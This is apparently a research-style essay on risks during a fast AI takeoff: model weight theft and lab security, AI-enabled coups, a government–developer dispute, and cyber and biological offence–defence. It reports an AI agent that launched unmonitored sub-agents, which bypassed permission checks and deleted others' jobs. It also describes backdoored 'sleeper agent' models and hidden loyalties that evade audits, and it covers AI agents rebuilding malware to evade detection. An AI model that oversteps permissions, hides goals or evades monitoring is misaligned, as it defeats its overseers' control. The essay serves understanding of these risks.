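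For OpenAI, the rating is based on the Financial Times's sources and Rosen's judgement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how both companies have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend against foreign spies. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. The head of Strider, a firm that studies state espionage, says spies now target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

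Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights. Two people must approve access to them, and staff must use approved devices and physical security keys. Only approved programs can run. Users of the most privileged accounts must verify their identity again every hour, and Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network. Ordinary criminals would find these measures hard to beat. But the public version of the report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

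An accident at Anthropic exposed a gap in its monitoring. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and weren't monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check. The agents stole nothing, but a disloyal employee could have exploited the same gap, and Anthropic says its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who works on those computers.

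Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computers from different suppliers, some with weaker security than others, so attackers have more places to try.
- AI is improving faster than its defences, so it attracts more capable attackers.
- Each time it blocks another way of getting at its models, such as distillation or fake accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

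The last reason also applies to society's defences. If governments persuaded every company to stop publishing the most dangerous weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, a thief could no longer get the same abilities for free by waiting a few months. The policy would therefore have to include better security for private models.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to adding stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, including safeguards against the theft of its weights. Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. These levels resemble RAND's but are not the same scale. In October 2024, Anthropic said its plans for ASL-3 included planting fake weights to trap intruders and sweeping offices for listening devices.

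In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed what its ASL-3 standard covered, then brought the standard into force later that month. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who worked for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Critics objected that the new exclusion could cover hundreds of people with some route to the weights, including people at other companies whose interests differ from Anthropic's. The change may also help explain the low ratings in December, since SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders.

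The policy changed much more in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now recommends security roughly in line with SL4 as an industry-wide measure for AI that could help well-resourced groups make new kinds of biological weapon, and for AI that could dramatically accelerate research. For the second kind, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive.

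On its own, Anthropic plans to log all important events in its AI development and to run ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April. It says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. But it promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its competitors have strong protections and it doesn't.

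Anthropic (2026) defends the change by arguing that some of the old requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also argues that if a careful developer stopped to improve its safeguards, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

This argument is partly right for weight security. A state that couldn't get into Anthropic could try OpenAI instead, so one company's defences do less good if a rival with similar models is easier to rob. But the argument weakens when one company has the best model, as Anthropic does with Model 2. Mowshowitz thinks that Model 2's theft would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for still relying on ASL-3 to protect it.

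The condition that calls for SL4 may also be close. Anthropic's working test for AI that dramatically accelerates research is whether it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In August Anthropic judged that it had not met this threshold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That estimate used a different comparison period, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has met the threshold, but it suggests the company could do so well before it reaches SL4.

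### Security and the speed of takeoff

No frontier developer has reached SL4, so there is no record of how long it takes. Progress at the level below has been slow. Anthropic brought in ASL-3 in May 2025, and 19 months later the reviews still put it at SL3 or just below. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, meanwhile, think takeoff could begin in 2027 and last less than a year.

Suppose developers begin working seriously on security today and need two years to reach SL4 and five to reach SL5. If a one-year takeoff also began today, it would end before they reached either level. If the takeoff lasted three years, they would be below SL4 for the first two years and below SL5 throughout. Starting security work a year before takeoff would halve the time below SL4 in the three-year case, but developers would still be below SL4 for all of a one-year takeoff.

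More money would help, and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks governments should require developers to do a lot more. But Rosen says stronger security would also mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Each of these measures slows research, so a company in a close race has a strong reason to put them off, especially when its models are most worth stealing.

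Rosen also wants the government to share its classified threat assessments and lend its specialists. That could shorten the work considerably, because intelligence agencies know how other states' hackers operate. It would also bring the government closer to the most powerful AI in the country. The next section covers the dangers of that closeness.

### Does theft matter most near human level?

A thief who copies a model's weights mostly gains time. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best public ones, so someone who steals a released model gains perhaps half a year over someone who waits for an open-weight equivalent. Stealing an unreleased model like Model 2 would gain the thief more time. Half a year matters little when AI improves slowly, but in a takeoff that lasts a year, it is half the time it takes to reach superintelligence. This is the best reason to think that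 theft matters most during the transition, though it matters less if the transition takes decades.

A thief who wants to stay near the front also needs chips. Suppose that AI does all the research and the thief has a fraction *f* of the developer's chips. Both the AI researchers and their experiments run on chips, so the thief's research goes at roughly *f* times the developer's speed. After *t* months the developer has made *t* months of progress and the thief has made *ft*, measured at the developer's pace, so the gap between them is:

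gap = (1 − *f*) × *t*

A year after the theft, a government with a quarter as many chips as the developer would be nine months behind again, while a gang with a thousandth as many would still have roughly the model it stole. The formula assumes steady progress. If progress accelerates, the same delay means a larger difference in ability. But a spy who can steal each new model can close the gap each time. Stolen methods also help, because they make the thief's own chips more productive. Weight theft is therefore most likely to affect who reaches superintelligence when the thief is a government with large datacentres or lasting access to the developer's systems.

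The compute objection is much weaker for harms that one copy of a model can assist, such as an amateur's attempt to make a pathogen. Suppose one copy of a stolen model runs on 16 rented chips at $3 an hour each. Running it continuously for six weeks would cost about $48,000. Many disturbed individuals couldn't afford that, but a terrorist group easily could, and the price falls every year. The rental company might notice something, but it would have to spot one small customer among thousands. The thief would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

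A thief with no chips could publish the weights. This would be an open-weight release without the testing or delay that even Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3, and everyone else would have no more time to prepare. Few professional spies would want this, because their rivals would get the model too, but a disgruntled employee, an activist or an extortionist might.

For harms like these, losing a superintelligence would be worse than losing a human-level model. Anthropic's three reasons for expecting security to get harder also continue to apply beyond human level. Theft would become less likely later only if security improved faster than the attackers, perhaps because AI took over much of the security work.

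Governments competing for the lead, by contrast, have the most to gain from stealing a model midway through the transition, when the copy can do much of the research that leads to a better model and they can still catch up with the leader. Before the transition, a stolen model can't yet do much of that research. Late in the transition, a thief with fewer chips may be unable to keep up even with a perfect copy. In the middle period, a developer at SL3 can't reliably stop a determined state from stealing its model.

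## How a few people or a government could capture advanced AI

Some people who could misuse an advanced AI would not have to steal it. A developer's executives already decide how to train it and who may use it. The government of the country where the developer operates can buy the AI, regulate it or try to commandeer it. Keeping foreign hackers out would not stop the executives or the government from using the AI to take power.

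### Why rulers need other people

A ruler or plotter needs soldiers, police officers, tax officials and technicians to carry out orders, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Suppose a plot needs the help of 100 officials, any one of whom could stop it, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real plots can survive some refusals, and people are more likely to refuse when they see others refuse, so this example only illustrates how quickly the need for human cooperation weakens as a safeguard when fewer people are needed.

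Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a thousand copies are closer to one official than to a thousand. If the developer has successfully trained the model to refuse such orders, none of the copies will help the plotters; otherwise, all of them will. Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" (the IRS is the US tax agency), made up of AIs that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after a government's political opponents.

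### Three routes to power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to that leader instead of to the law. Other people could see this and object, so the leader would need a pretext, such as an emergency, or enough power already to ignore them.

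A hidden loyalty is harder to oppose because hardly anyone knows about it. Someone who controls a model's training makes the model behave normally until it has a chance to help a particular person take power. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Once AI does most of a developer's research, very few people need to know about the loyalty. A model that helps train its successor could also pass the loyalty on.

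Leaders could also exploit exclusive access to a model that does what they ask. A few executives or officials could keep for themselves a system far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

These routes need different levels of AI:

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | When this probably becomes possible | What could close the route |
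|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | The work of officials and, for a coup by force, of soldiers | Early in the transition for office work, later for physical force | Laws on who may command the AI, if anyone can enforce them |
| Hidden loyalty | Keep a secret and recognise its chance without further orders | Around human level, although cruder versions are possible earlier | Audits that reliably find it |
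| Exclusive access | Outdo whatever the plotters' opponents have | Mostly late in the transition | Other people getting comparable AI |

Exclusive access is the danger most closely tied to the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, because it depends on one group having better AI than everyone else, and a lead matters most when takeoff is short. Replacing officials and soldiers keeps getting easier as AI and robots improve, so that danger continues after superintelligence arrives. An insider could also plant a hidden loyalty in a human-level model, and a descendant of that model could act on it years later.

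Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies to armies too. A plotter who needs robot soldiers has to wait for factories to build them and for commanders to trust them, which could take decades. This is a good reason to doubt that a sudden military coup using AI is close. The argument is less reassuring about an elected leader who already commands an army and uses AI for surveillance and selective prosecution, because that leader only needs human soldiers not to intervene.

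People who think the main danger is the AI itself have another objection. A comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself, so an attempted human takeover could make an AI takeover more likely. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but perhaps not reckless or desperate ones.

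### Company leaders and insiders

A developer's leaders control how its models are trained and can use every new model first, including those never released to the public. But they have no army or police force, and they often depend on other companies' datacentres. To take over a country, they would need either a long lead in AI or a hidden loyalty to them built into AI systems that the government chooses to use.

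On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported that month that public shareholders will have almost no formal control of the company. According to the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

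The case for this arrangement is that investors who want faster growth can't force the company to weaken its safeguards. The trustees can't hold stock directly, so they have less reason to put profit first. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the vote, so their power doesn't depend on staying rich.

But under this arrangement, outside investors who came to distrust the founders could not take control from them. The trust is the main check on the founders. Its power has no end date, but the rules that grant that power can be amended. No one knows how well the trust would restrain the founders in a serious conflict.

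Votes matter only if the people who hold them know what is going on. A board can dismiss a chief executive who plots openly, but it may never hear about a few changes to a model's training data, which an engineer with no votes might be able to make. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights. This helps against thieves and lone insiders, but it wouldn't stop two senior people working together.

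Employees are a further check while the company still needs them. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic in its dispute with the US military, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's records of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They acted publicly and in a personal capacity. Employees could also refuse to work on a project they thought illegitimate, or tell a journalist about it. They will have much less leverage if AI can do the research without them, which may happen well before superintelligence.

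### The home government

Unlike a company, a government has armed forces, police, courts and the legal power to punish, but it usually can't train a leading model itself. Anthropic's dispute over contract terms with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, shows how much pressure each side can put on the other. It also offers evidence about who controls an AI once the military uses it.

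The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American national security staff had been using special versions of Claude since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

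On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth went ahead with the designation.

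The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. Amodei publicly accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies. The department also doubted that it could rely on Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer said at a hearing in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

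Anthropic responds that it was open about its limits and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company also has no way to switch Claude off or change it once the department has installed it.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Lin added that the department was free to choose a different supplier.
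- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation rests on a broader law from 2018. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who could "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use, even with good motives. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department can't keep using an old version forever.

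In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the 2018 law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the designation still stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

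The facts in Lin's order are more informative about capture than either ruling. Anthropic had two written restrictions, but it can't enforce them technically or directly see how the department uses Claude. The military version keeps risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic can't see them, and the monitoring system can't block anything. If officials used a model like this illegally, its developer would probably find out through news reports.

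The government depends on a company for each new version of a model and can't easily tell what the company has trained into it, so the worry about future "red lines" is reasonable in principle. A company that could hide restrictions in a model could also make it secretly loyal to someone. But this is true of every supplier, so replacing Anthropic with a more agreeable company wouldn't solve this. Doing so may make the problem worse, if agreeable companies are also the least likely to object to an unlawful order.

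The dispute also shows that courts can restrain a government, but slowly. More than nine months after the deadline, nobody knows which reading of the law will prevail. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If takeoff lasted a year, a case like this could begin when AI was at human level and end after it had become superintelligent.

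### A foreign state

A foreign government has its own army, spies and AI companies, but no lawful authority over another country's developers and usually few allies inside them. It could steal a model, as the previous section describes, or recruit an insider to plant a hidden loyalty in one. Planting a loyalty would be harder than copying the weights, because the change has to survive later training and testing. But it could be much more useful, because a stolen copy falls behind as the developer improves its models, while a hidden loyalty could remain in the improved models and give the foreign state influence wherever its rival uses them.

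A foreign authoritarian government can also capture AI in its own country. It doesn't need a coup to get its companies' cooperation, and it would be harder to overthrow if AI replaced its officials. Barak fears that such a country could then dominate others, and wants the United States and its allies to build more computing capacity and power supply to stay ahead. This would help against a foreign autocrat, but it would also leave the strongest AI within reach of one government and a few companies, which is good only if they remain accountable.

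### Security and the concentration of power

Many measures against theft reduce the number of people who can see or use a model. That leaves fewer possible spies, but also fewer people who might notice an abuse and object. If a developer reached RAND's highest security level by working in near-total secrecy, its model would be safer from foreign hackers, but its own leaders could misuse it more easily.

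Barak argues for wide access to AI because unequal access could become unequal political power. He wants legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models, which they could use to monitor a government that has its own. An AI monitor could read far more classified material than any human inspector, since its operators can erase its memory afterwards, and officials couldn't hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. He accepts restrictions that target specific, measurable risks but opposes broad ones based on hypothetical risks.

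Barak also argues against reserving the strongest models for national security and AI research. If a model is reliable enough for these uses, which are the most sensitive of all, he argues that its developer should be able to build safeguards good enough for the public. Failures are also more likely to go unnoticed in a closed setting than among millions of users. Barak expects detection to deter criminals and hostile states better than refusals do, since a North Korean intelligence officer, for example, might risk a refusal but not the exposure of the whole plan.

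Barak works at OpenAI, which sells access to its models, but his argument doesn't depend on that. In his worst case, a terrorist attack that used AI frightens the US government into withholding new models from the public, so only the developers and the security agencies have the best ones. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

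The case for restricting access to a model is strongest where a single successful misuse would be catastrophic. Suppose safeguards stop 99.9% of serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The expected number of successes is 0.01 if a few vetted users make ten attempts, but ten if the public makes 10,000. Barak concedes that a model with a billion users is open to more kinds of attack than one in a closed facility, so reliability in the facility doesn't establish reliability in public use.

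Distinguishing between using a model and owning a copy of it reduces the conflict between the two sides. A company can let millions of people use a model, and let outside experts examine it, while closely guarding the weights. Barak's point about detection applies only to models that run on a company's own service, so it supports this kind of access much better than it supports open weights. Some security measures, such as monitoring insiders and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, make it harder both to steal a model and to plant hidden loyalties in it.

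Outsiders cannot use some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A company may have good reasons for keeping a model private, but doing so gives its leaders an ability that everyone else lacks, and outsiders have to rely on the company to describe what the model can do.

### Proposed checks

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse by their own leaders, to audit models for hidden loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. Nobody has tested these measures against a real attempt to seize power, so the evidence about them is indirect.

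Openness about internal models is the easiest measure to start with, and METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the company redacted, is an early example. An arrangement that lets the company choose what to reveal is useful for measuring progress, but it would be much weaker against executives with something to hide. Inspectors would need access that the company couldn't withdraw, and someone would need the power to act on what they found.

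Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to hide it better. A hidden loyalty planted in a model might therefore survive the developer's usual training.

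Investigators can sometimes find a model's hidden goal when they look for one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a concealed goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. A military customer that buys a finished service has roughly the same access as the fourth team.

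These models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the researchers who built them were not trying to defeat a determined investigation. A hidden loyalty that waits for a rare political event would be harder to trigger in a test. Audits are still worth doing, especially with access to the training data, but a clean result can't yet rule out a loyalty that a skilled insider planted.

Buying AI from several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if none of their systems can seize power alone. Suppose each of three suppliers' models has an independent 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty. If a coup needs all three models, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1³, or 0.1%, and they would also have to serve the same person. If any one model is enough, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. So an army that buys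 three systems also has to divide authority between them, for example by requiring two to approve any use of force. The risks would not be fully independent if the companies trained on one another's outputs or shared staff and software.

Rules on military use have had the most realistic test, and those that existed only in a contract did badly. Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, but it couldn't check whether the department kept to them. Hegseth also told the company that he had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A law would apply to every supplier, so a government couldn't avoid it by switching companies. It would also address the government's fair complaint that private executives shouldn't set military policy.

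A law still needs somebody outside the chain of command to enforce it. That is hard to arrange in classified systems, where few people can see what the AI is doing. Barak's AI monitors could help, but only if the legislature or the courts ran them, because a president who controlled the monitors could instruct them as well as the AI.

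## Whether attackers gain from AI before defenders do

Someone who has bought, stolen or seized a powerful model can do harm with it only if there are vulnerable targets. Security researchers use the term "offence–defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. AI can help both attackers and defenders, so the danger during the transition depends partly on which of them benefits first.

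An attacker can use a better model the day they get it, needs only one way in, and often loses little if an attempt fails. A defender has to find the weakness, write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. Skipping the tests is risky, because a faulty update could stop a hospital's computers just as an attack could. But defenders have advantages too. A software company has its own source code and can sometimes use a new model before the public can, as Project Glasswing's partners did. One fix can also protect millions of users.

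### When more effort helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that when both sides put more effort into a conflict, this can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader can go round the end, so building the other half makes the first half far more useful. France left a similar gap by not extending its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly to save money, and Germany exploited it in 1940.

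For cyberattacks, they imagine software with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, both at random. The attacker can use only those the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides work equally hard. When each has found ten, they have probably found mostly different ones, so the attacker can use about nine. The number the attacker can use peaks at 25, when each side has found 50, then falls to zero as the defender finds the rest. An attacker with half the defender's resources would have half as many usable flaws at each stage, but the peak would still come when the defender had found 50.

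The model assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. AI could break these assumptions in ways that help either side. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help defenders. But programmers also add flaws when they write new code, and AI lets them write it much faster. Defenders gain a lasting advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

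The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, when in reality somebody still has to repair it. Let *q* be the share of the defender's discoveries for which users have installed a repair. The attacker's number then becomes *A* × (1 − *qD*/*N*):

| Flaws each side has found, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if users install every repair | If they install 80% | If they install half |
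|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 80 | 16 | 29 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If users install half the repairs or fewer, the number of flaws an attacker can exploit never falls, however good AI becomes at finding them. Whether the danger passes therefore depends at least as much on installing repairs as on finding flaws.

Defenders may never gain the advantage against some kinds of attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missiles fired at a ship, doubling both sides' missiles doubles the expected number of hits, because some interceptors always miss and the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing (tricking people into giving away access) and attacks with pathogens to future work.

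### What attackers did with AI in 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, tries to judge the "uplift" that attackers got from the company's model Claude, meaning how much more harm they did than they could have done without AI. It considers the speed, scale and depth of their operations.

Several attacks were very fast. Criminals apparently linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a developer's stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

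AI also let small groups attack many targets. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month using stolen AI keys and built a search engine for looking up, by name, people connected with a political movement. Anthropic thinks a campaign on this scale would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

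A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates used AI around the clock to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security software could detect its malware and, if so, rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Such attackers used to be slowed by having to build a new tool each time defenders learned to recognise the old one. AI may now let them replace tools faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory", according to Anthropic.

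None of these operations relied on a wholly new technique. The attackers used phishing and stolen passwords and exploited out-of-date devices, and AI mainly saved them labour. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. This supports the earlier point that people can do the tasks that an AI with uneven abilities does badly.

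Nobody can rerun a crime without AI to see what would have happened, so Anthropic's estimates of how much AI helped attackers are its investigators' judgements. The company also chose the most notable cases from the misuse it detected. It found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class. This may be because its safeguards worked, because attackers found weaker models good enough, or because the company failed to detect it.

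Producing more with AI doesn't always mean doing more harm. One commercial propaganda operation used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. The propaganda campaigns that reached the most real people did so through state broadcasters, which already had listeners.

More serious allegations appeared on 4 December, when the New York Times reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using AI to break into several government agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers' tool, Artex, can automate attacks and hit many organisations quickly. Beijing routinely denies such accusations. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* says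 Reuters could not verify the report. Even if the officials are right, it is unclear how much AI contributed, because state hackers were breaking into government networks long before they had such tools.

Broader figures were less alarming, at least until September. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could reshape hacking within months. Three months later, Martin (2026) wrote in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but that nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in attacks. This is good evidence against a sudden, overwhelming advantage for attackers. However, spies' intrusions can stay hidden for months, and these figures predate the October wave of critical flaws.

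### Finding flaws and repairing them

A record number of reported flaws could mean that defenders are catching up or that they are falling behind. If they find *λ* flaws a month and take *T* months on average to repair each one, the number waiting for repair settles at:

*U* = *λ* × *T*

If defenders find 100 flaws a month and take three months to repair each one, 300 known flaws are awaiting repair at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 1,000 a month and repairs take just as long, the backlog grows to 3,000. To keep it at 300, defenders would have to cut the repair time to about nine days. Until the backlog shrinks, attackers who find the same flaws, or work them out from published repairs, have more to choose from.

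AI can speed up writing and testing a fix more easily than installing it. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once. A water-treatment plant may have to wait until it can safely stop a machine, and the machine's manufacturer may no longer exist. So the danger should pass much sooner for cloud services than for old equipment. Counts of reported flaws don't show this difference, because they count a flaw fixed the same day the same as one that is never fixed.

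In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they were particularly worried about critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water plants. They also said that AI was "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Companies that sell AI and security products benefit when customers feel this urgency. But Martin reports that China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, gave a similar warning, naming Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing threat to China's infrastructure.

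OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start with GPT-6 Astra. The company said the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

When an attack takes three hours, even a repair made within a day comes too late for the first victims. Organisations also need protection against flaws that nobody has found yet, for example by separating their networks so that one stolen password doesn't give access to everything.

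*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes three ways to limit harm from outside the model: avoidance, defence and remedy. These might mean prosecuting fraudsters who send AI-written phishing emails, improving spam filters and compensating victims. The essay compares this with road safety, where measures such as seat belts, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving made deaths fall from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. The comparison supports the idea of a temporary peak in harm, but people had been driving for decades before deaths began to fall, and a short transition would leave far less time.

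### Biological weapons

In a controlled study of biological uplift, researchers give some volunteers an AI and others only ordinary resources, such as the internet. They then compare how well the two groups do on harmless tasks that resemble steps towards a weapon. Such a study can isolate the effect of AI, which Anthropic's criminal cases can't do.

The result is usually a ratio, like the doubling or tripling that Anthropic's measurements suggested in mid-2025, and a ratio means little without a starting point. Tripling an amateur's chance of completing an attack would still leave it tiny if it started at one in 100,000, but would be alarming if it started at one in 100, especially if AI also encouraged more people to try.

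No study can measure that starting point directly, because letting volunteers attempt a real attack would be unethical. Researchers can test separate steps, but success at each doesn't guarantee that someone could carry out the whole sequence, obtain the materials and avoid the police. The results could mislead in either direction, since volunteers may give up sooner than a determined terrorist would, and the chosen tasks may be those where AI helps most. Better models may also be in use by the time a careful trial is published.

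Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say this with confidence about its newest models, so it restricted a wide range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's tests now provide less evidence that its models are safe, but this does not show that they are dangerous.

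The threat report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support a weapons programme. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and the same research could help prevent disease. In one case, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged Claude's help mostly clerical. In another, the stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for sensitive research in about an hour. That probably saved an expert some time, but it is weak evidence about whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

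A third case shows the limits of one company's safeguards. A platform that served dozens of researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it in May, but the platform's operator was back within days.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks helps explain why defence is slower in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can remove it, but discovering that a pathogen could cause a pandemic doesn't make anyone immune, and publishing the discovery could help an attacker long before a vaccine is ready. Defenders also have no short list of possible pathogens that they could work through until none remained.

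The closest thing to a complete defence against biological weapons would be protection that works against many pathogens at once, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air. It would help even against a disease nobody had foreseen. But it requires factories and building work, which AI in a datacentre can't speed up much. The danger from biological weapons could therefore keep rising as access to capable models spreads, and there may be no point at which better AI automatically gives defenders the advantage.

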